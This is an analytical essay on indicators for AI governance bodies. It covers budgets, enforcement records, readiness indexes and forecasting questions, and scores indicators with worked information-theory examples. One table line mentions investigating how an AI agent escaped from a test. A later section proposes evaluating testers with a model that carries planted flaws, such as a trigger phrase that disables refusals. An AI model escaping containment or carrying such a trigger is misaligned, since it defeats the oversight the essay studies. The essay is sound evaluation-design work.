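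The table below sorts the items into the kinds of indicator used so far. Only the resources of public bodies that govern AI count as inputs. Laws, bodies, plans, powers, schemes and memberships count as formal indicators. An item counts as an output only if there is a record that officials did something, such as investigating a company or running an emergency exercise. The last column holds everything else, mainly AI progress and work by companies and researchers.

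| Work | Items | Input | Formal | Output | Outcome | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| World Internet Conference | 130 | 2 | 67 | 44 | 0 | 17 |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | 25 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 192 items are inputs. Some classifications are debatable, and a reader could fairly move a dozen or so items between the formal and output columns. For example, several formal items concern official guidance, which could count as an output because somebody had to write it. But even if training schemes and dedicated posts counted as staff resources, only about half a dozen of the 130 readiness questions would be inputs.

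Forecasting questions are harder to classify as a group. Anyone can propose one on a website such as Metaculus, and a small change in wording can turn a question about an input into one about an output.

### Scenarios without a capable or incapable state

The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. It divided these into 28 smaller ones, none of which is a government's ability to oversee AI. The closest is international cooperation, where in the best case countries agree on shared standards. Malicious use and effects on society are outcomes, but the scenarios don't link them to how well any agency does its job.

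In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best models. Close allies, including Britain, get limited access several months after the US government. Nothing in the scenario shows whether AISI has the people or computers to test the models when Britain gets access, although AISI staff helped write the scenarios.

The omission is partly deliberate. The scenarios leave out any British government action so that departments can use them to test their own policies. This is a good reason to leave out policy but a weaker reason to leave out capacity. How well compulsory testing before release would work in Take-Off, for example, would depend heavily on whether anyone could carry out the tests. The Government Office for Science itself concludes that the results depend on "governance, incentives and institutional capacity".

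Users of the scenarios can add state capacity themselves. For example, the office suggests testing a shock in which official checks on AI systems fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the scenarios for the health and care system. It assumed that AI would be advanced, and reinterpreted the uncertainty about security as whether governance can manage the risks without making the country less competitive. It also compared the futures on several themes, including "capability and readiness".

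The Centre for Future Generations reduced a longer list of factors to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. It then cut the 512 possible combinations to about ten by removing those its researchers thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The only governance factor is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the most powerful models. A yes-or-no format suits treaties, which countries have either signed or not, but is poorly suited to an agency's competence, which varies by degree.

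The Centre learned from the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that AI futures should sit within broader patterns of "governance capacity", inequality and sustainability. Yet capacity is neither among the nine factors nor among those the Centre lists as rejected.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does imagine states that differ in what they manage to do, but these differences follow from the plot. The two variables that separate its five main scenarios are how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. In one ending, criminals use a freely available model for a wave of automated hacking. Governments ban the open publication of large models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a cyber police force with emergency powers. Enforcement is inconsistent, and governments often ignore attacks on their rivals.

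Scenarios do contain inputs of another kind, namely resources for building AI. The Government Office for Science treats computing power, data and capital as uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations charts the computing power of the largest training run in each scenario, and it defines rivalry between the United States and China partly by government projects of more than $10 billion, which would fund a race to build AI. Readers could easily get the impression that these scenarios measure governments by their resources, which may explain some of the suspicion that scenarios favour inputs.

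### An index that rewards enforcement

The readiness index contradicts the suspicion most directly. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, grouped the index's 130 questions into 22 indicators. For each indicator, researchers placed a country in tier S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

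To reach tier A on 16 of the index's 22 indicators, a country needs at least one record of something its government has done. For example, the indicator on AI laws requires a penalty or an investigation, and the one on sharing information about risks requires an exercise with other countries. No indicator requires evidence of funding for tier A, and only two require it for tier S.

Even the two funding questions do not measure how much a government spends. One is whether dedicated budgets for AI governance, including money for a national AI safety institute, are public, so AISI's £66 million and CAISI's $10 million would both get a "yes".

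The outputs are also yes-or-no records, so a regulator gains nothing by splitting one case into three, as it could with the totals that the SEC used to publish. But one penalty between January 2024 and August 2026 counts as much as a hundred, and a yes is easy to get on some of the outputs. Taking part in talks on AI at the UN or the OECD is enough for one of them.

Requiring enforcement can also penalise a country for having well-behaved companies. To reach tier A for controlling how companies deploy AI, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. Only five of the 24 countries reached tier A or S. The other 19 may include countries with weak regulators as well as countries where no system needed stopping. By contrast, 16 countries reached tier A or S for setting standards, which requires no enforcement.

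The index has no outcome questions. The closest are whether officials followed an auditor's recommendations, whether they checked that fixes made after an incident worked, and whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety tests. All three are closer to outcomes than a count of reports is, but none shows that harm decreased.

### Scoring policy on paper

Prabhakar and colleagues leave out enforcement records. An evaluator gathers a country's official documents up to a fixed date and scores each part of the framework from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), citing the text that supports the score. Some criteria, such as economic growth and public trust, sound like outcomes, but the evaluator scores them only on what the documents promise. A government could therefore get the top score for growth even if its economy were shrinking.

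The framework's treatment of resources shows how far a document can be from money. The five categories have equal weight, and so do the criteria within each category and the parts within each criterion. The category on feasibility has six criteria. One is wholly about resources, and another has four parts, one of which is about an oversight body's funding and staff. Together, these items carry

1/5 × 1/6 × (1 + 1/4) = 1/24,

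or about 4% of the total score. The share would be slightly higher if it included material elsewhere on whether public institutions can hire experts.

A country can earn most of those marks without spending anything. A realistic assessment of the money a policy needs earns 4 out of 5 on financial resources. A government that correctly calculated that its testing centre needed $84 million, then gave it $10 million, could still get a 4. The item on oversight bodies is stricter, because a 4 requires dedicated funding or a significant budget.

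Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this preference. They write that their framework "favors features that can be documented", and that it can underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules and overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces. They suggest that later studies compare the scores with enforcement actions and budgets, so they treat both outputs and inputs as evidence of whether a policy works in practice.

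This preference probably explains the large number of formal items better than any theory of government does. A researcher abroad can read a Korean statute, quote the relevant article and let a colleague check the quotation. Finding out how many people enforce the statute is harder, because many governments do not report spending on AI oversight separately. The OECD has a similar problem with its index of national AI policies. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the index combines policy actions with the observable outputs of a country's AI sector, and that the OECD warns that comparable data are limited.

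Inputs are rare in scenarios and indexes, but they dominate some discussions of AI governance. IFP's estimate for CAISI and many of the complaints about the AI Office are about money and staff. Several things could explain this focus on inputs, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Valuing government by its cost

Economists have long measured government by its inputs. In the national accounts, which countries use to calculate GDP, statisticians value a haircut or a car at its market price. State school lessons and navy patrols have no market price, so for decades statisticians valued most government services at what they cost to provide, mainly wages.

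Under this convention, a government's measured productivity can never change. Productivity is an index of output divided by an index of inputs, so setting the two equal makes it 1 every year, whatever the government achieves. If AISI's budget rose from £66 million to £106 million a year, for example, its measured output would rise by 61% before any adjustment for pay and prices, even if it tested no more models than before.

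The 2005 Atkinson Review, led by Tony Atkinson for Britain's statistics office, urged statisticians to measure government output directly wherever they could, for example by counting treatments or pupils, and to adjust for quality. Manning and Holt quote the review's definition of quality. Britain had already begun measuring some services directly in 1998.

Direct measures of output can also mislead. If statisticians measured a fire service by the fires it attended, a successful campaign for smoke alarms would look like a fall in output. A count of the flaws AISI finds has the same problem. Defence output is even harder to measure, because there are no individual patients or pupils to count, and statisticians kept valuing it at cost after changing their methods for health and education. AISI's work is more like defence than surgery in this respect, because everyone who uses a safer model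 benefits at once.

This history shows that measuring government by its inputs is an old practice and not simply a lazy one, but it is weak evidence about why AI analysts do the same. None of the four works in the table cites the convention, and IFP, which does count money, was estimating the cost of a centre. A more modest conclusion is that AI analysts and national accountants face the same difficulty and sometimes fall back on the same solution.

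### What a forecaster can settle

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging the outcome. Without them, two forecasters who disagreed can read the same events and both claim to have been right. But the questions with the clearest answers are often not the most important. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, and his colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance.

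It is tempting to conclude that rigour favours inputs. The made-up questions below suggest that it favours whatever an authority has to announce.

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will Congress give CAISSI at least $20 million for fiscal 2027? | Input | The spending law, if it names the centre |
| Will the EU extend the AI Act to models in testing before 2028? | Formal | The EU's official journal |
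| Will the Commission open formal proceedings against OpenAI before April 2027? | Output | A Commission announcement |
| Will CAISSI complete 60 evaluations by the end of 2027? | Output | Nothing, unless the centre updates its count |
| Will AISI's testing prevent a serious attack in 2027? | Outcome | Nothing, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

The question about formal proceedings concerns work done, and it is at least as easy to settle as the one about CAISSI's budget. The question about 60 evaluations is hard to settle only because CAISSI stopped publishing assessments in July and has given no new total since May. What a government publishes therefore affects which questions a forecaster can ask.

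Questions about quality and outcomes are harder to pose rigorously than questions about inputs. One remedy is to break a broad question into several narrower ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this in its Foretell project, where forecasters predicted measurable indicators related to larger scenarios. The method still depends on choosing the right indicators, because an accurate forecast of a poor proxy gives little information about the larger question.

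The availability of numbers can also affect scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered many measures before choosing to chart the size of the largest training run and how well AI does research on AI. It says it included charts partly because quantitative benchmarks are so common in AI. For the second measure, it could use a Metaculus forecast of AI systems' scores on a published test as a baseline, but nobody runs a comparable standard test of regulators.

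### How much history there is

Forecasts may also favour inputs because budgets have long annual series, which let forecasters see how fast they usually change. Counts of enforcement actions by AI bodies are new and close to zero. By early December 2026, the AI Office had gone four months without issuing a fine. At 95% confidence, that rules out only an average above about nine fines a year, so the record is consistent with a true rate of either one or six.

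The argument works well for older agencies such as the SEC, but AI bodies have short budget histories too, so their past growth is a poor guide to their next budget. AISI dates from 2023 and has had only a few annual budgets. CAISSI has had a temporary loan, two changes of name and a request that would nearly triple its funding.

Governments publish their spending plans in advance, which still gives budgets one advantage that does not depend on a long history. Regulators cannot do the same for fines, because announcing how many they would impose in a year would mean prejudging cases.

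### What legislatures can change

People who want a government to do more about AI usually have to ask for something a legislature can provide, such as money or staff. Congress can vote to give CAISI another $10 million, but it can't vote for the centre to find more serious flaws. IFP asked for $84 million, Voss wanted more than 200 staff in two units of the AI Office, and Obernolte proposed $100 million.

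The contrast with the scenarios supports this explanation. Advocates who were asking for money wrote about little besides budgets, while the Government Office for Science, which was not asking for money, left public budgets for overseeing AI out of its list of uncertainties. The comparison is loose because the documents also differ in purpose and length, but this explanation fits them better than the idea that everyone who thinks about the future prefers inputs.

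However, advocates often cite outputs as well as inputs. The SEC and Ireland's data protection authority, for example, both used their enforcement records, an output, to justify asking for an input. AI bodies are less able to make this kind of argument, because most have few outputs to cite or can't publish them.

Legislators care about more than money. The letters Budd and Khanna wrote in 2026 were about CAISI's missing reports, and the debate over whether the AI Act covers models in testing is about legal powers. Politicians can change all of these, so this explanation accounts for interest in formal indicators about as well as for interest in inputs.

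### Agencies whose work is hard to see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gives a reason why output measures suit some agencies and not others. He sorts agencies into four types by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's, and they are tasks rather than agencies because each AI body does several kinds of work.

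| Wilson's type | Work visible? | Results visible? | Standard example | Comparable AI task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions | Retesting a model to see whether a fix has closed a known gap |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Running a standard set of tests on a new model |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Finding out how an AI agent escaped from a test |
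| Coping | No | No | Diplomacy | Persuading a foreign government to drop a planned rule |

Counting works best for production tasks. If AISI retests ten flaws and finds eight fixed, both numbers are informative. For procedural tasks, the count is accurate but may have little to do with safety, and managers may start to value following the procedure over what it achieves. For craft tasks, it makes more sense to judge the result and leave the method to the staff, because an investigator who finds the cause of an accident after three interviews has done better than one who finds nothing after 30.

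Inputs are most tempting as indicators for coping tasks, because there is little else to measure. Much of CAISSI's work against foreign rules would happen in private meetings, and a government that drops a planned rule may have done so for its own reasons. An outsider can find out little beyond how many people work on the task and what they cost.

Wilson was writing mainly about what managers can see. Outsiders see less, and what they see can change suddenly. Since CAISSI stopped publishing assessments, even its routine testing has looked like coping work from the outside. One might therefore expect public debate about CAISSI to turn towards its budget. This has happened to some extent, as Obernolte responded to the July break-in by calling for more resources. But when the reports stopped appearing, several members of Congress asked for them to be released.

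The four types are also a reason to doubt any single measure for a whole AI body. The AI Office's information requests are procedural work, while a contested case against a large developer is closer to craft, since the judgment is public but much of the preparation isn't. Adding the two together would hide this difference, as would reporting only the number of staff who did both.

### The case for inputs over long periods

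Someone forecasting what AI governance will look like in 2031 may have good reasons to start with inputs, because the meaning of an output can change quickly. AISI's narrow cyber suite is already almost too easy for the best models, so a count of tests from it will be a poor guide to what AISI can do in five years. Funding and staff numbers will still be comparable, at least after an adjustment for pay. Inputs are not perfectly stable either, because a fixed computing budget covers fewer full tests as tasks get longer and need more tokens.

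A second reason is that resources may last longer than the conditions that help or hinder an agency's work. Suppose that an agency's output is *R* × *q*, where *R* is its resources and *q* is the work it gets from each unit of resources, both relative to a typical agency. *q* depends on things like leadership, access to models and permission to publish. If unusual values of both tend to drift back to normal, the forecast for *h* years ahead is

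*R*^(*r*^*h*) × *q*^(*s*^*h*),

where *r* and *s* show how much of the difference from normal, on a logarithmic scale, survives each year.

If *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.4, which are both guesses, resources change slowly and working conditions change fast. Agency A has twice the typical resources but gets half the typical work from each unit, perhaps because it has lost access to new models. Agency B has half the typical resources but gets twice the typical work from each unit. Both produce the same amount today, so a count of outputs can't distinguish them.

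| | Agency A (large, temporarily held back) | Agency B (small, temporarily efficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Output today | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecast for 1 year ahead | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Forecast for 5 years ahead | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Forecast for 10 years ahead | 1.27 | 0.79 |

After five years, the better-resourced agency would produce more than twice as much as the other. The gap would then narrow, because today's budget also becomes less informative over time. A forecaster who knew only the agencies' outputs would have predicted no gap.

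The sudden end of CAISSI's publications and AISI's brief loss of access to new models give this argument some support. Publication and access can change within weeks, so a forecast for 2031 should probably not assume that today's conditions will last.

But the conclusion depends on *r* being larger than *s*. If the two values were swapped, Agency B would be the one producing more than twice as much after five years. AI bodies' resources do not look especially stable, since AISI's budget may soon rise by more than a third and CAISSI's could double. The Dutch data protection authority's budget grew for years without a significant increase in fines, which suggests that some differences in how much work agencies get from their resources last. If AI bodies also differ in this way, a long-range forecast based on their budgets could rank them wrongly.

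## How could a forecaster choose better indicators?

A forecaster can compare a budget with a count of evaluations by asking how much knowing each would change the forecast of a later outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has turned this idea into a method for writing forecasting questions.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or its risks, and asked each how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year and would change that estimate a lot. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

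The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Learning the answer to the best interview question would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by an expected 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

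The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because people often write popular questions out of interest in the topic itself, not to predict extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator.

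Someone studying the bodies that govern AI could use the same steps with a nearer outcome. They could ask a model tester, a former regulator and a company's security chief which events in 2027 would most change their forecast of whether a government will find a serious breach and act on it within 90 days. Forecasters would then give three probabilities for each event. The original project was laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

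A simpler version leaves out the probabilities. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a workshop whose participants imagined that advanced AI would arrive in 2030 and chose questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before. Each participant had ten points to share among the questions. A question about laws on company safety policies, outside audits and transparency tied for first place with one about a public list of AI safety incidents. Both are mainly formal indicators, and Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* planned to add another, on a global treaty to share AI's benefits. The points show what the participants considered important, but nobody had to say how much an answer would change a forecast.

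### Measuring information in bits

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a project with FRI co-authors, set out the formula behind this approach. Let *U* be the outcome and *Q* a yes-or-no indicator. The forecaster now gives *U* a probability *p*, and would change it to *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. If *q* is the chance of a yes, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

*I*(*U*; *Q*) = *H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)],

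where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Statisticians call *I* the mutual information of *U* and *Q*. An indicator scores well if its two possible values would lead to very different forecasts and neither value is almost certain in advance.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a government will find a serious breach and act on it within 90 days. One indicator is whether the AI body's budget rises. Another is whether the body publishes good results from its tests on time. Each has a 50% chance of happening.

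| | Budget indicator | Output indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a yes | 45% | 60% |
| Forecast after a no | 35% | 20% |
| Uncertainty before, in bits | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Expected uncertainty after, in bits | 0.963 | 0.846 |
| Information, in bits | 0.0075 | 0.125 |

The output indicator moves the forecast four times as far as the budget indicator does and gives about 16 times as much information, because information grows roughly with the square of the shift. Dai and colleagues compared average prices on the betting site Polymarket from one day to the next around randomly chosen moments, and found that they moved by about 0.007 bits on average. The budget indicator in the example therefore gives about as much information as a day or two of ordinary news.

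The example assumes that outputs are more informative, so it isn't evidence that they are. A budget could be much more informative for a body close to the minimum it needs. If new money for CAISSI would raise the forecast to 55% and a refusal would lower it to 25%, the budget question would give 0.069 bits, nine times as much as in the table.

### Questions that never resolve

An output question provides no information if nobody can resolve it. If it resolves with probability *r*, whatever the answer, its expected information is *r* × 0.125 bits. Assuming that the budget question always resolves, its expected information is 0.0075 bits, which is higher only when *r* is below about 6%.

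Most forecasting questions resolve far more often than that. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. With *r* at 92%, the output question would still give 0.115 bits. Even at 10%, roughly the share of its evaluations that CAISSI had published by the spring, the output question would give slightly more information than the budget question. If CAISSI stays silent, as it has since July, the budget question would give much more.

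Data can also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the answer. An expert checked 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues' AI system had written and judged that three needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the data needed for the other two.

The calculation with *r* fails when an agency stops publishing because its results are bad. Suppose the agency in the example publishes every good result and hides every bad one. Half the questions resolve, so the formula gives about 0.062 bits. But a forecaster who knows the agency's habits will read silence as a bad result, lower the forecast to 20% and get the full 0.125 bits. If the forecaster ignores the silence, the forecast will stay at 40% when the true chance is 20%.

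People often make the second forecaster's mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Forecasters of AI bodies get little feedback, because the truth about an unpublished evaluation may never come out.

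Selective silence also misleads analysts who use past cases to learn which indicators work. An analyst might judge an indicator by how much uncertainty falls, on average, after each published result. In the example, every published result would be good and move the forecast from 40% to 60%. Those forecasts are equally uncertain, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the indicator gives no information.

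Dai and colleagues prefer a measure that scores the size of an update in either direction, which would give 0.117 bits for each published result. But they score questions that can't be resolved as zero, so that AI models gain nothing by writing vague ones. With half the results hidden, their average would be 0.058 bits, less than half the true value. They state that their estimates need an unbiased selection of results, and they defend this assumption on the grounds that events, not researchers, decide the answers. That argument is sound for elections and arrests but much weaker for an agency's own test results, because the agency, or the government above it, decides what to release.

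An agency may also stay silent because of an order unrelated to its results. Suppose there is an even chance that officials have forbidden it to publish anything, and that otherwise it hides only bad results. Silence should then lower the forecast chance of a good result to 33%, not 20%. Because of the reported order to stop publishing, CAISSI's silence on leading American models is weak evidence that its tests went badly.

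Forecasters can solve much of the problem by asking whether the agency will publish a good result by a certain date and counting silence as a no, so that the question always resolves. If there were a 50% chance of a gag order, this question would give 0.039 bits of information, about five times as much as the budget question. It would measure permission to publish as well as ability, which may be what the forecaster wants if the later outcome also depends on officials speaking up.

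### Why the wording matters

Two questions on the same subject can give very different amounts of information. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to write indicator questions for 293 Polymarket bets and measured how far prices moved when each indicator resolved. One bet was on whether anyone would return any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025. A question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the price jumped on the day of the first arrests. A question about whether they would arrest and charge one scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them.

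Questions about the AI Office have the same problem. Bloomberg has reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, so the start of those proceedings would surprise few people, much like the charges in Paris. A forecaster would probably learn more by asking whether the Commission will finish a case.

Dai and colleagues also noticed that many of one model's high-scoring questions were about public announcements or statements of intent. These coincided with price movements but seemed to help other forecasters less than questions about concrete actions did. They read the examples by hand, so this is only suggestive.

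AI could reduce the work of finding good questions, but the models in the study were not yet good at it. Only the three strongest clearly beat a randomly chosen moment, and the best scored 0.016 bits. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Testing ability directly

An outsider can test an agency by giving it a task with a known right answer and checking the result. A forecaster then doesn't have to rely on what the agency has or what it chooses to report. The test still measures work done, but the agency can't choose an easy case or hide a bad result.

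Three of the economists who had scored securities regulators on their formal powers in 2006 later helped run such a test on post offices. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and colleagues posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the country's five largest cities. Each letter was addressed to an invented business on an invented street, but with a real city and, where one existed, a real postcode. The envelope also had an American return address and a request to send the letter back if nobody could deliver it.

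The street had to be false because, with a real street and a false business name, a helpful postman might have left the letter at the building, and the researchers couldn't have known whether he had done that or thrown it away. They enclosed only a single sheet of paper, so there was nothing worth stealing. Every country in the study had signed a convention that requires it to return undeliverable letters at the sending country's expense.

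The researchers posted the letters between December 2010 and February 2011 and waited until February 2012.

| | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 159 countries | 59% | 35% |
| High-income countries | 85% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 9% |
| Czech Republic | 100% | 100% |
| Britain | 90% | 20% |
| Russia | 0% | 0% |

*Measures of mail efficiency* (2014), the full country list by Chong, La Porta and colleagues, gives the British figures. Britain looks excellent without a deadline and poor with one, which again shows how much the criterion matters. Ten letters is also a small sample, so Russia's zero is compatible with a true return rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence.

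Countries that returned more letters tended to have better ratings for bureaucratic quality (a correlation of 0.56) and less red tape, so even this simple task may indicate how well a government works. The test also left little room for corruption, since a postal worker had no way to ask the sender for a bribe.

Chong and colleagues estimated each country's output per postal worker from the share of letters returned and the country's total mail, then examined what explained the differences. Equipment, measured by letter boxes per employee, and technology, measured by the sophistication of the sorting database, together accounted for about 30% of the variation. The best databases include street names, so a machine can spot a false street at once. Technology seemed to matter more than equipment. A one-standard-deviation increase in database sophistication was associated with about 155% more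 output per worker, compared with about 55% for a one-standard-deviation increase in letter boxes per employee.

Management mattered too. Countries that hired public employees on merit did better, but relative public-sector pay had no clear relation to the results. Measures of civil service professionalism explained about another eight percentage points of the variation. In most comparisons that included those measures, the effect of letter boxes was no longer distinguishable from zero.

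This is only modest evidence against input indicators. The researchers accept that they can't show what caused the differences, since some other feature of a country could improve both its management and its postal service. They also divided output by the number of staff, so the study can't show whether a post office that hires more people returns more letters. But it does show that two post offices with similar equipment per worker can perform very differently.

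### What would the test be for an AI body?

The closest equivalent for a testing body would be a model with planted flaws. A developer would copy an existing model and add, say, ten flaws, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals. An independent group would keep the list of flaws. AISI and CAISI would each get the same copy, the same number of tokens and two weeks, and the group would record how many flaws each team found and how quickly.

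This would remove much of the ambiguity in counts of flaws found, because both teams would face the same number of flaws. Ten flaws would again be too few for a precise estimate. A team that found eight of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, while finding 32 out of 40 would narrow the range to about 64% to 91%. The test would also miss some of what matters most, such as the ability to find new kinds of flaw, because people can plant only the kinds they have already thought of.

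The AI Office needs a different test because much of its work begins with information from companies. A senior Commission official could arrange for a company to file a mock incident report without telling the staff who handle it. The organisers would time how long the staff took to ask the right follow-up question and to alert someone with the power to act. Outsiders shouldn't do this on their own because a false report, unlike a stray letter sent to a post office, could pull investigators away from a real incident.

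Either test would work best if staff didn't know when to expect it. The planted flaws would also have to change each time, or the teams would learn to look for the previous ones.

### Four pairs of questions

The four pairs of questions below are original suggestions, and no forecasting platform hosts them. Each pair has one question about an input and one about an output. A forecaster could estimate how much each answer would change their forecast of whether a serious breach would be found and acted on within 90 days, then drop the questions that would barely change it.

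**CAISSI's funding and speed**

*Will Congress provide at least $20 million for CAISSI for fiscal 2027?* This resolves yes only if a spending law enacted by 30 September 2027, or the explanatory statement published with it, assigns at least that much to the centre under any of its names. The weakness is that Congress may not name the centre, since $20 million is only 0.02% of the about $81 billion recommended in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. NIST could then give the centre more than $20 million from its general funds, and the question would still resolve no.

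*How many days will CAISSI take to publish an evaluation of a new model?* This question covers the first new language model that each of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI releases to the public between 1 January and 30 September 2027, excluding any developer that releases none. Each model's count is the number of days from its release until CAISSI's website carries a report with at least one numerical test result for it, or 90 if no report appears within 90 days. The answer is the median count. CAISSI took 31 days for GLM-5.2 and 7 for Kimi K3. Fixing the list in advance stops CAISSI from improving its score by publishing only its fastest work, but a score of 90 could mean either that it can't test the models or that it can't publish the results.

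**AISI's funding and the flaws that developers fix**

*Will AISI have a budget of at least £90 million for 2027–28?* This resolves yes if a government document or ministerial answer published by 31 March 2028 gives a figure at least that high for AISI alone, and no otherwise. The weakness is that a no could mean only that nobody published the figure.

*Will at least 80% of the flaws that AISI retests be fixed?* This question resolves yes if, by 31 March 2028, AISI publishes retests of at least ten safeguard flaws that it found in 2027, and at least 80% of the original attacks no longer work. It resolves no if AISI publishes nothing. This indicator measures safety more directly than a count of flaws found, but a developer could block the exact attack and leave the underlying weakness in place. AISI would also choose which flaws to retest.

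**The AI Office's staff and its first big case**

*Will the AI Office's safety unit have at least 60 staff in July 2027?* This resolves yes if a Commission document or an answer to the European Parliament, published by 31 December 2027, reports at least 60 people in post in July. Vacant posts don't count, and the question resolves no if no figure appears. A reorganisation could change the number without anyone joining or leaving.

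*Will the Commission finish a case about OpenAI's July 2026 break-in by the end of 2027?* The question resolves yes if the Commission announces by 31 December 2027 that it has imposed a fine, ordered a correction, accepted binding commitments or closed the case without action. Opening proceedings isn't enough. Closing the case counts because a regulator that investigates properly and finds no breach has done its job. However, a quick closure could also mean the Office gave up, and one case is a small sample.

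**AISI's computing power and its skill**

*Will AISI allow at least 200 million tokens per attempt in its cyber tests?* This resolves yes if AISI publishes results by 31 December 2027 for at least three models, each tested on at least 20 cyber tasks with that cap or a higher one, and no otherwise. AISI used a cap of 50 million in mid-2026, a quarter of this threshold. If tokens become much cheaper, a higher cap may not mean that AISI has more resources.

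*Will AISI find at least seven of ten planted flaws within two weeks?* This question resolves yes or no if an independent organiser publishes the result of such a test by 31 December 2028, and is void if nobody runs one. It would be the most direct measure of the eight but will probably be void, since no developer or institute has announced such a test. If the chance of a test is 10%, the question would beat the budget indicator in the example only if it were worth more than 0.075 bits when it resolves.
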